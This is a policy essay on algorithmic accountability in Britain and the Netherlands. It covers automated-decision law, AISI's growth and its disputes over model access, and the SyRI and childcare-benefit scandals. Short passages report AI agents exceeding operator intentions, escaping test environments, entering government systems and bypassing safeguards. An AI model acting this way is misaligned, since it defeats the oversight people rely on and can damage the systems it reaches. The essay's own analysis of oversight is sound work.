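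Meanwhile Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Data protection law had largely prohibited decisions with legal or similarly serious effects if no human was meaningfully involved. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has generally allowed them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Erskine-Fox describes this change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

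The change would probably have made little difference to the visa tool, because an official made each decision and both versions of the law apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement. It is unclear whether spending six minutes on a green application counts as meaningful. The new Act requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which could help a future claimant. But it also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government whose departments use these tools can also define the test.

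### Whether public law can reach a model developer

Judicial review and the equality duty apply to public bodies. The equality duty also covers a private company while it carries out a public function, so a contractor that decided visa applications might fall under it. A company that only licenses a model to the Home Office, or releases one publicly, is not carrying out a public function. A claimant can therefore challenge the Home Office for relying on a model's summary of an asylum interview, but cannot use judicial review to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic for releasing the model.

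*Bridges* creates some indirect pressure, because a department that must find out whether its software is biased needs either information from the supplier or tests of its own, and it can refuse to buy without them. The barristers' opinion for the Open Rights Group extends this reasoning to language models, arguing that the Home Office must investigate the accuracy of its asylum tools, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and the alternatives. The argument is strong, because neither the equality duty nor the general duty to make reasonable enquiries depends on the kind of software. If a court adopted it, that would be a clear case of carry-over, but so far it is only the opinion of lawyers commissioned by a campaign group.

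Even a successful legal challenge would have limited reach. A court could quash an asylum decision or declare the department's use of a tool unlawful, but it could not order the developer to retrain the model or withdraw it from sale. The enquiries would also concern the department's own use. The Home Office can properly ask whether a model summarises Eritrean interviews less accurately than Iranian ones, but it does not have to establish, before using the model for that work, whether it can also help someone attack a power grid.

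The courts' procedures make even the narrower case difficult. Sales explained in his lecture that judicial review normally involves no live witnesses, little expert evidence and no order to disclose documents. Judges rely instead on the public body to explain the facts candidly. Sales thought challenges to automated decisions might require disclosure of code and cross-examination of experts, at considerable expense. If an outside company built the model, the department may not know the answers the court needs.

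Data protection law does reach developers, because it covers any organisation that handles personal data. In its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), the ICO reports that it is questioning 11 major developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) about how they protect such data. The same strategy includes the police audits, so one regulator now oversees both kinds of technology. As with California's Department of Technology, that alone is not carry-over. The ICO also focuses on personal information, so it would have little oversight of a model that could design a weapon but leaked nobody's data.

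Public law would matter more directly if Britain gave a regulator power over frontier models. AISI has no such power, so it makes few decisions that a developer would need to challenge in court. If Parliament gave AISI that power, its use would be subject to judicial review, and developers would be the most likely claimants.

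## Britain's data ethics centre and its AI Security Institute

When the British government founded AISI in November 2023, it already had a five-year-old body that worked on the ethics of algorithms, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre had reviewed algorithmic bias and helped write the template that departments now use to describe their algorithms to the public. The two bodies belonged to the same department for the next 14 months, so the centre could easily pass on its experience with government algorithms to the people who test frontier models.

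| Date | Data ethics centre | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Opens in June | |
| 2020 | Reviews algorithmic bias | |
| November 2021 | Transparency standard appears | |
| September 2023 | Loses its advisory board | Its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, gains an advisory board |
| November 2023 | | Opens as the AI Safety Institute |
| February 2024 | Becomes the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit | |
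| January–February 2025 | Breaks up | Becomes the AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | Transparency standard moves to the culture department | Moves to the Cabinet Office |

### What became of the data ethics centre

The centre opened two years before the exam and visa affairs, so neither prompted its creation. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, its advisory board was supposed to find gaps in the rules, set out good practice in using data and tell ministers when they needed new laws. The centre mostly produced guidance. It could advise a department to check an algorithm for bias but could not require the department to do so.

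A former board member told reporters anonymously that members had at first assumed the centre would leave government or get a statutory footing, with its duties and powers set out in an Act of Parliament. Neither happened. The former member said of the government, "They weren't invested in what we were doing." In five years the board worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and in 2023 the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) absorbed the centre completely.

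DSIT closed the board on 9 September 2023 without a public announcement. A few days earlier, the government had named the advisers to its Frontier AI Taskforce, the £100 million body that became AISI. A DSIT spokesperson said that the board's fixed term had ended and that the department wanted to draw on a wider group of experts. The former member suspected that the prime minister's office preferred to think about threats to human survival because "it avoids having to consider the detail of what is happening now".

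The former board member had just lost the seat and is not a neutral witness, and there is no sign that the taskforce took money or staff from the centre. The centre was also struggling before frontier AI became a priority. The same person said that few public bodies had adopted its transparency standard and that the government had not promoted the standard even in its AI white paper of March 2023.

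Murray (2025), a minister at DSIT, told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the centre's change of name in February 2024 did not change its remit. At the end of the 2023–24 financial year, the unit had the equivalent of about 32.9 full-time staff. Murray gave no figure for the year before because the centre then belonged to a different department, so it is unclear whether it was already shrinking.

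DSIT broke up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in January 2025. The unit's last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), lists where its work and staff went. The staff who worked on responsible AI in the public sector, including algorithmic transparency, joined the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government's shared digital services. Work on AI assurance, which means testing and certifying AI systems, went to a new AI Opportunities Unit. The team that studied public attitudes joined a digital inclusion team.

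Nine months later, Murray gave Parliament two accounts of this on consecutive days. On 20 October 2025, *Innovation* (Murray, 2025) repeated the list from the blog post. On 21 October, asked how many people in GDS now did equivalent work, Murray replied that there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of GDS, and that other policy teams had absorbed the unit's functions.

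The two answers are hard to reconcile. The second may have meant only that GDS had merged the unit's work with that of another data ethics team, leaving no separate group to count. Either way, Parliament did not get a number, and the government may still have 33 people doing this work or as few as ten.

AISI appears in none of these official accounts of the break-up, so they contain no example of staff, methods or remit passing to it. AISI had been running in the same department for more than a year when the unit broke up, so DSIT could have moved people there but chose other destinations. An individual may still have moved to AISI, or a tester there may have borrowed from the centre's guidance, without a minister mentioning it.

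### The transparency standard

The centre's most lasting product is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government published in November 2021. It is the template for records in the UK's algorithm register, where public bodies explain what a tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions about citizens.

*Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites England's exam affair as one of the failures that show why such a standard is necessary. The standard may be the closest thing Britain has to an institution that came out of a scandal, and the timing fits, since it appeared 15 months after the A-level results. However, this explanation comes from the standard's supporters, more than four years after its publication, and the centre was already working on algorithmic bias before the results came out.

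The exam affair also gives only weak support to the case for a register, because Ofqual did publish its method, but only on results day. A record can prevent harm only if it is published early enough for somebody to object before officials start to rely on the tool.

The standard was voluntary for its first few years, and most public bodies ignored it. In 2025 the government made it mandatory for central departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers). The Government Digital Service, which now runs the standard, counted just over 70 records in May 2025, and by April 2026 there were 125. By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year.

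GDS overstates the result when it calls it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The target excluded arm's-length bodies, even though the rule applies to them, and it excluded any tool that a department adopted or noticed after March 2025. The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews was still missing in June 2026.

It is not clear what happens to a department that leaves a tool off the register. GDS says it has offered public bodies tailored sessions to help them list their tools and write records, but it mentions no inspections or penalties in its account of its progress. An outsider can spot a missing record only by learning about the tool some other way, which is the problem a register is supposed to solve.

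In March 2026 GDS evaluated whether the records improve public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. It reports that the evaluation "provided insights" for future policy, but not what they were. GDS describes the evaluation as an analysis of the published records, which can show whether they are clear and complete. To find out whether the records affect trust, researchers would have to ask members of the public, preferably comparing people who had read a record with people who had not.

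Trust is also a doubtful measure of success. An honest record for the asylum tool would report its error rate in the pilot, and a reader could understand that record correctly and trust the Home Office less as a result.

On paper, the standard already covers general-purpose models, because a department that uses one to influence decisions about people is supposed to publish a record. This is a modest carry-over, but like the equality duty, the standard applies only to the department's own use of the model.

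### How AISI was built

AISI's founders worried about different harms. The government had set up the taskforce to assess frontier systems that could endanger public safety and global security, and it opened AISI after the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition is broad enough to include a false accusation of benefit fraud.

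AISI's work is much narrower. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about the institute in 2025, he described risks from malicious people who misuse models and from models that act without human direction. Neither category covers the risk of an official relying on a bad formula.

The taskforce also had far more money. It began with £100 million, whereas the data ethics centre's 33 staff would have cost a few million pounds a year at ordinary civil service salaries. By October 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, the minister for AI told Parliament (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The autumn Budget then added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the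 sand*, 2026). The announcement gives no separate figure for AISI's budget.

AISI seems to have hired most of its experts from outside government. As evidence that it has attracted unusual talent, Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite an article by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, on urgent and specialist recruitment. This would be consistent with AISI having built its technical staff from scratch instead of inheriting them from an older unit.

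AISI's work helps to explain why. In May 2026 it published tests of how long a cyber task the best models can finish dependably. From the end of 2024 onwards, that length had doubled every five months. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reported this result to Parliament in September. Staff who run such tests have to design hacking tasks of graded difficulty, give a model the tools to attempt them, and judge whether a failure reflects the model or the test. People who had spent years writing guidance on fairness would have needed a lot of retraining to do this.

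AISI has had accidents despite its skill. In the same statement, Narayan listed it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended that summer. A public body that runs dangerous models needs outside oversight. Yet on the day of Narayan's statement, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to AISI's director that they had asked in July for a meeting and nobody had confirmed it until that week.

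### The end of the technology department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT the same month. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out where DSIT's responsibilities went. AISI, AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. GDS, and with it the transparency standard, moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Science and innovation went to the business department.

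In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop called the change a mistake. She argued that reorganisations take money and months of attention, and that DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. The minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments, and GDS belongs to neither.

One department therefore promotes AI in government while another keeps the public record of it. In principle this is an improvement, because the people who run the register no longer work for the minister who wants more AI. But GDS also includes the government's AI development team, so it is not independent of the technology either. And if the Cabinet Office fails to record a tool, GDS has no obvious way to make it comply.

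AISI, meanwhile, got closer to the prime minister. That turned out to be useful within two months.

### Losing access and getting it back

In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI. It said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The reasoning has some basis, because a model that finds flaws in software is a threat to everyone who has not yet repaired them, and a government might well want to repair its own systems first.

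But the White House may not have been the only obstacle. By 9 September, about two weeks before the request became public, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the later episode as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. AISI could respond to both refusals only with persuasion, whether or not Washington was behind the first.

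Persuasion worked. In his October statement, Narayan credited weeks of talks with the companies and the American government, including a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The only one he named, Gemini 4 Argon, came from Google, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

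Getting access to a model is difficult, and even with access, AISI cannot order the company to delay its release. Suppose AISI gets a model two weeks before release and finds that it can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's network. AISI can tell the company, which may well fix the problem. If the company thinks the finding is exaggerated, AISI can tell ministers, who can complain.

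### The ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the AI Security Institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise and identified ten gaps in the British framework.

Five of them concern the period before a model's release. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, has no statutory power to obtain a model, does not independently verify companies' safety claims, has too few controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models, and does not require evidence of safety before release. Another three concern what happens when something goes wrong. Companies do not have to report incidents, the government cannot restrict or halt a model, and people harmed by a model have inadequate means of redress. The committee also wanted better protection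 for whistleblowers and stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed because the public can download the model.

Several of these gaps hardly arose in the exam and visa affairs. Nobody needed a special power to halt Ofqual's model, because the government controlled it. The missing legal powers and the lack of redress are older complaints. The data ethics centre never had any powers. On redress, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had warned in September that no single body coordinates AI regulation, so some people will be harmed and have nowhere to take their case. The committee also thought technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. If that happened with the asylum tool, the Home Office would have to answer for errors that only the developer could correct.

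The business committee thinks Britain may need five measures together: targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights and remedies, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Of these, the rights framework is the one that would have helped a wrongly graded pupil or a refused visa applicant, but the MPs do not present it in their summary as a lesson from those cases. They say public trust was damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

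### The cyber security bill

By then ministers had already begun to look for powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. They were exploring ways to do this in September, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, was a convenient place to add them because it was already before Parliament.

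The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with the details to follow in secondary legislation, which ministers make under an Act. But Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that what appears to be the same clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

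Both descriptions may be accurate, since a clause can grant a wide power for a modest purpose and leave the limits to later rules. If Smith is right, the amendment could fill the gap in access to models that the committee identified, at least for cyber security. It is less certain to cover a model whose main danger is biological. It would also be difficult to enforce against a company with its staff and computers in California, unless the company cared about its British customers.

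The first version of the Bill, which was prompted partly by fear of powerful AI, left open whether it would apply to the state. In late November a cyberattack took offline some services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits. Burnham said AI had probably assisted the attack. The Prime Minister's Office then promised an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules.

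### A letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's directors told Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

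Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain leads the group. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The data ethics centre never had a hearing like that. Its board's interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, said nobody had discussed with him the decision to close the board. The AI Security Institute has far more political support than the centre ever did.

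But AISI could lose that support. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July, and a prime minister's interest can fade as quickly. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator with the power to license developers, says the government has already promised the institute a statutory footing. AISI still does not have one three years after it opened, and the data ethics centre's board had waited five years for the same thing.

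### A clean start or a loss of experience

AISI arguably benefited from starting afresh. It needed people who could attack a model and measure the result, and the older centre employed few if any of them. It also needed companies to hand over their most valuable products voluntarily, which they were probably more willing to do for researchers who would find their bugs than for officials who might use the findings in a discrimination case. Starting afresh also avoided a merger with a body that ministers had neglected for years. Nobody can test how AISI would have done otherwise, but its quick progress supports this view.

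The data ethics centre was an advisory body that had no powers and did not decide complaints. Britain's experience of redress and legal powers belonged to judges, claimants' lawyers such as those at Foxglove, and the ICO, all of whom kept working after the centre had gone. The opposing view, that Britain discarded this experience, therefore gives the centre too much credit.

The centre did know first-hand how voluntary arrangements work out. Few public bodies published records while the transparency standard was optional, and records covering all the known tools appeared only after the government had made the standard compulsory and set a deadline. AISI still relied on voluntary cooperation. That was a reasonable choice in 2023, because a law would have taken years and the companies were willing to cooperate. By September 2026, though, the government had had three years to prepare for a time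 when companies would no longer cooperate.

The data ethics centre had a team that studied public attitudes to technology. It might have been worth keeping close to AISI, but in January 2025 DSIT moved it to work on digital inclusion. The first gap on the MPs' list is that Britain has never decided which risks from AI are acceptable. The committee insists that this is a decision for elected government, not for technical experts or companies, and ministers will need to know what the public is prepared to tolerate in order to make it.

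## Dutch welfare fraud detection: the SyRI ruling and the childcare benefits scandal

On 5 February 2020, a Dutch court ruled on the lawfulness of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a risk-scoring system that the Dutch social affairs ministry used to look for benefit and tax fraud. No British court had the chance to make such a ruling in the visa case. Eleven months later, the Dutch cabinet resigned over a different system, a risk model that the tax authority used on childcare benefit claims. Separate agencies ran the two systems for different purposes, though some accounts treat them as one.

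### How SyRI selected people

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces SyRI to earlier experiments. In one that began in 2005, officials in 65 municipalities compared the water consumption of people on social assistance with the living arrangements they had declared. Such projects ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the law that provided one passed without meaningful debate, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it.

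A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister to run the system, usually on a particular neighbourhood. They sent their files to a foundation that replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the records and compared them with a risk model. The foundation then decoded the records of anyone the model flagged and passed them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate. If the analysts agreed that a person was worth investigating, the minister sent a risk report to the agencies. The report did not by itself stop anyone's benefits, but it could stay in a register for two years.

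The model added up points for each risk indicator, with more for rarer circumstances, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a possible hit. The ministry kept the real points secret, but suppose a mismatch between two registered addresses earns four points, a fast-growing bank balance earns five, and the threshold is eight. A woman with both indicators would score nine. She may have inherited some money and moved house recently, but she couldn't explain this to the analysts because she wouldn't know she had a score.

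The government launched five projects under the new law, all in what it called problem districts. DutchNews.nl (2019) cited an earlier newspaper report that it was unclear whether SyRI had found any fraud in four of the areas.

### What the court found disproportionate

Several civil liberties groups sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The last condition includes proportionality, meaning a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

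The judges accepted much of the government's case, including that fraud was a serious problem and that new technology should help to fight it. The state put the fraud at €153 million in social security and a further €500 million to €1 billion in welfare. The judges also held that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. They did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to provide a proper legal basis, because they found that it failed the proportionality test anyway.

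Secrecy was the main reason. The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. It refused to disclose the model or the indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour, so the court could not check that description. The court accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning, a form of machine learning whose workings are hard to inspect, but pointed out that the law allowed it.

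Secrecy also left residents unable to defend themselves. The law required a notice in the Government Gazette at the start of a project, but officials did not have to tell people about processing their data or issuing a risk report on them. People could ask to see the register, though few would think to.

The judges also saw a risk that SyRI would discriminate by making links based on low income or an immigrant background. They did not find that it actually discriminated, and they said that using it only in poor districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But without seeing the model, they could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with the risk. The police in *Bridges* lost for a similar reason, since they had not checked their cameras for bias.

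The other main defect was that the law allowed so much data to be used without an independent check. It listed 17 categories, including debts, pensions, education and health insurance, and the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each agency judged whether its own files were necessary for a project, but nobody independent had to judge what the combined files would reveal. A committee advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The ministry had not carried out a privacy assessment for each project, although there were only five.

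### What the court left permitted

The court struck down the provisions that specifically authorised SyRI. It left in place agencies' general power to share data to fight fraud and held that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8. Earlier Dutch judgments allowing officials to link limited sets of data using objective criteria still stood. The court also refused to order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data it had collected.

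The SyRI ruling may still allow a government to keep a model secret. The judges objected to a hidden model "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", so a government could argue that giving an independent inspector full access is an adequate substitute for publication.

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, said the decision set "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow", as quoted in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). It gave campaigners a reasoned judgment to cite, which the British visa settlement had not. But it came from a district court and concerned one statute, and it showed the government fairly precisely how to write a better statute.

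### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents paid for childcare and received a benefit towards the cost. The tax authority paid it in advance based on estimates and calculated the final amount after the year ended, so honest parents often had to pay something back. But Blokker's *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* explains that officials took an all-or-nothing approach if they suspected fraud. They reclaimed the entire benefit for the year, even if the problem was a clerical error.

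Between 2012 and 2018, the tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters. Many received demands for tens of thousands of euros, and fines could reach the full amount of the alleged fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* describes families pushed into poverty, couples who separated and some people who died by suicide. Most victims had immigrant backgrounds.

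The Dutch data protection regulator's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) gives the most exact account of how the tax authority used nationality. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm that estimated the risk of errors in a claim from dozens of indicators. The riskiest claims went to officials for manual review. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Applicants with only foreign nationalities counted as non-Dutch, which, combined with other indicators, raised their chance of a review.

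According to the regulator's decision, the model counted a Dutch parent who also held a Moroccan passport as Dutch, although many accounts, including one by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, say that it used dual nationality. But the tax authority kept second nationalities it did not need in a separate database, and its staff searched by nationality when they looked for organised fraud. In May 2018 the database still held the dual nationality of more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Removing the nationality indicator from the model would not have ended the discrimination, because officials could search by nationality themselves.

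### The risk model and the repayment rule

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that discrimination was central to the model's design from the start. The regulator's findings support this for the period from 2016, since it judged both the indicator and the searches discriminatory. But the model only chose whose claims officials would examine, not how much a parent had to repay.

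To separate the two effects in a simplified example, suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents each receive €10,000 a year, and one in ten parents in each group has made a €500 mistake. Officials can check 200 claims. If a model that uses nationality selects 50 Dutch and 150 non-Dutch parents, officials find 5 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 15 among the non-Dutch parents. With a model that ignores nationality and selects 100 parents from each group, they find 10 mistakes in each.

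| Model uses nationality? | Officials reclaim | Dutch parents repay | Non-Dutch parents repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The whole year's benefit | €50,000 | €150,000 | €200,000 |
| No | The whole year's benefit | €100,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Yes | The mistake only | €2,500 | €7,500 | €10,000 |
| No | The mistake only | €5,000 | €5,000 | €10,000 |

The algorithm largely determined which parents were harmed, and the repayment rule largely determined how badly. Fixing the algorithm spreads the harm evenly between Dutch and non-Dutch parents but doesn't reduce the total. Fixing the repayment rule removes 95% of the cost, though non-Dutch parents still pay three times as much as Dutch parents.

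The example generously assumes that officials treated everyone alike after the model had made its selection. The tax authority also ran a fraud blacklist. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports an internal investigation's finding that people had instructed staff to consider nationality and appearance when judging whether someone was a fraud risk.

OpenGlobalRights notes that the tax authority was already making mistaken demands in the late 2000s, years before it had the model. In 2013 the government increased the authority's budget on condition that it reduce fraud, so it had a reason to find fraud whatever software it used. It adopted the model shortly afterwards.

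### Why parliament and the courts did not stop it

Parliament had several chances to prevent the scandal. One came in 2004, when it was considering the benefits legislation. The Council of State, which advises on bills, warned that to avoid grave injustices, officials needed a hardship clause that let them reduce a repayment demand if it was unreasonable in a particular case. Most Dutch social security laws have such a clause, but the government left it out and too few members of parliament objected.

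In 2013 the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had been fraudulently claiming Dutch benefits. The government responded with a tougher anti-fraud bill. The state secretary for finance warned that strict rules could hurt innocent people, and the Council of State warned against rushing. Most members of parliament wanted even stricter rules. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously within about six months of the debate on the gang.

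The national ombudsman published critical reports in 2013, 2015 and 2017, but only a few members of parliament pursued the problem. Ministers made their work harder by withholding documents, arguing that the documents contained officials' personal opinions on policy. For a long time, ministers also gave parliament incomplete information about the use of nationality.

The courts had the power to help individual parents, but for years they made matters worse. The Council of State, which is also the country's highest administrative court, read the legislation as requiring full repayment and overruled lower courts that tried a milder reading. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the same legislation allowed the tax authority to consider whether a demand was disproportionate.

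This reversal complicates the case against the legislature. If the law had allowed proportionate demands all along, parliament's harsh drafting was not enough to cause the disaster, and the tax authority and the judges share the blame for reading it so strictly. They also reinforced each other. Each judgment in the tax authority's favour upheld its policy, so its managers had little reason to reconsider.

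Judges could see the size of the repayment demands in the cases before them, and parliament could read the ombudsman's reports, but they were not willing to act when fighting fraud was popular. A better explanation of the algorithm would not have solved that. The lack of information did matter for the discrimination, which was harder to see in any one parent's file.

Some controls worked in the end. A few persistent members of parliament and journalists exposed the scandal, a parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The same parties later returned to government under the same prime minister, Mark Rutte.

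### Fines and paperwork at the tax authority

The data protection regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 for the illegal uses of nationality. A €3.7 million fine for the blacklist followed in April 2022. According to *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, the second fine included €750,000 for false and outdated information and €450,000 because the tax authority waited more than a year before asking its own privacy officer for advice on the risks.

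A ministry pays fines from public money, so these penalties probably mattered more as a public finding of illegality than as a deterrent. The later work on compliance is a better test of whether the tax authority changed. The regulator's *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) reports on interviews with 32 people about how the tax authority organises its privacy work.

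It found real improvements. In 2025 the tax authority's leadership set out who was responsible for what, adopted compulsory procedures for registering its uses of personal data and told every division to complete all mandatory privacy assessments by the end of the year. But staff still disagreed about who had the final say on interpreting privacy law, and legal advice sat in personal archives and mailboxes because there was no central place to store it. Nobody had an overview of what the organisation still had to do to comply with the law. Managers were getting better at monitoring whether divisions did the required work, but checks on its quality lagged.

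Five years after the resignation, the tax authority was producing more documents and had more people who could answer questions about them, but the regulator could not yet say that the authority had the problem under control. This is some gain in oversight capacity, since an inspector can work much faster with a complete register and a named person responsible. But such a gain is especially easy to mistake for a change in how officials treat people.

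### Whether the profiling stopped

SyRI ended with the ruling, but similar work continued under other names. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* recounts how journalists requested documents from the city of Utrecht and discovered that officials had kept profiling dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. The indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The national benefits authority contributed a risk model that flagged suspicious addresses, the same model that had been part of the childcare scandal.

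Lawyers and campaigners in the SyRI case said the government had carried on with a slightly altered version of the system. Their complaint was fair, but the ruling had made this easier by leaving the general power to share data intact. An official could claim to be using that power rather than SyRI, and only a new lawsuit would have tested the claim.

The minister for social affairs, Carola Schouten, ordered an external review. In November 2023 the government announced a halt to all neighbourhood projects aimed at benefit fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024). The court had supplied the argument for this change of practice, but the change came almost four years after the judgment and required a long series of investigations by reporters. The same article quotes one privacy officer's internal warning, "We will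 find fraud here because we have looked", which describes the feedback loop that British campaigners alleged in the visa tool.

Other agencies had also continued to use such systems. DutchNews.nl's *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023) reported that the foreign ministry had been scoring applicants for short-stay visas since 2015 and was still doing so in April 2023, although its own privacy chief had recommended dropping the system. The education agency DUO used risk profiles from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for those living away from home. An analysis in Amnesty International's *Netherlands* concluded that the system discriminated by race and by economic and social situation. DUO kept using it for three years after the SyRI ruling and two years after the cabinet resigned over discrimination by another agency.

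The government also sought wider powers. After the resignation, parliament had before it a bill, which critics called "Super-SyRI", that would let public agencies and private parties pool data and analyse it with algorithms to fight serious crime. New legislation was in principle a proper answer to the judgment, because the court had accepted data sharing itself and objected to the missing safeguards. But the bill covered more data than SyRI, and rights groups warned that it would permit the kind of profiling that had harmed the childcare claimants. OpenGlobalRights concluded that the two victories meant little, though it welcomed the government's promise of a compulsory algorithm register.

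In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government created partly because of the childcare scandal, agreed with much of this criticism in *Principes voor profilering*. It recommended halting data-driven profiling in the enforcement of fraud and criminal law until safeguards were in place. According to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), the commission complained that political debate dwells on single incidents and seldom addresses whether profiling is a suitable method at all. It gave the example of a 2023 judgment that barred the border police from using skin colour to choose whom to check. The government had decided that the ruling applied only to that case.

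The Dutch government (2026) has postponed its reply to the profiling report until it responds to the commission's final report. In June Beckerman (2026), a member of parliament, proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* that the government carry out the recommendations. Two of the groups that had sued over SyRI also urged members of parliament to take up the commission's advice, in a letter published as Privacy First's *Commissiedebat 21 mei 2026 inzake Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026). These groups may be the ruling's most lasting contribution to oversight, since they know how to bring such a case and have kept watching officials.

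### SyRI and general-purpose models

The later Dutch disputes over neighbourhoods, visas, student grants and policing are all about governments profiling people. No court or legislator in these disputes relied on SyRI in a matter about general-purpose models, though one may have done so elsewhere.

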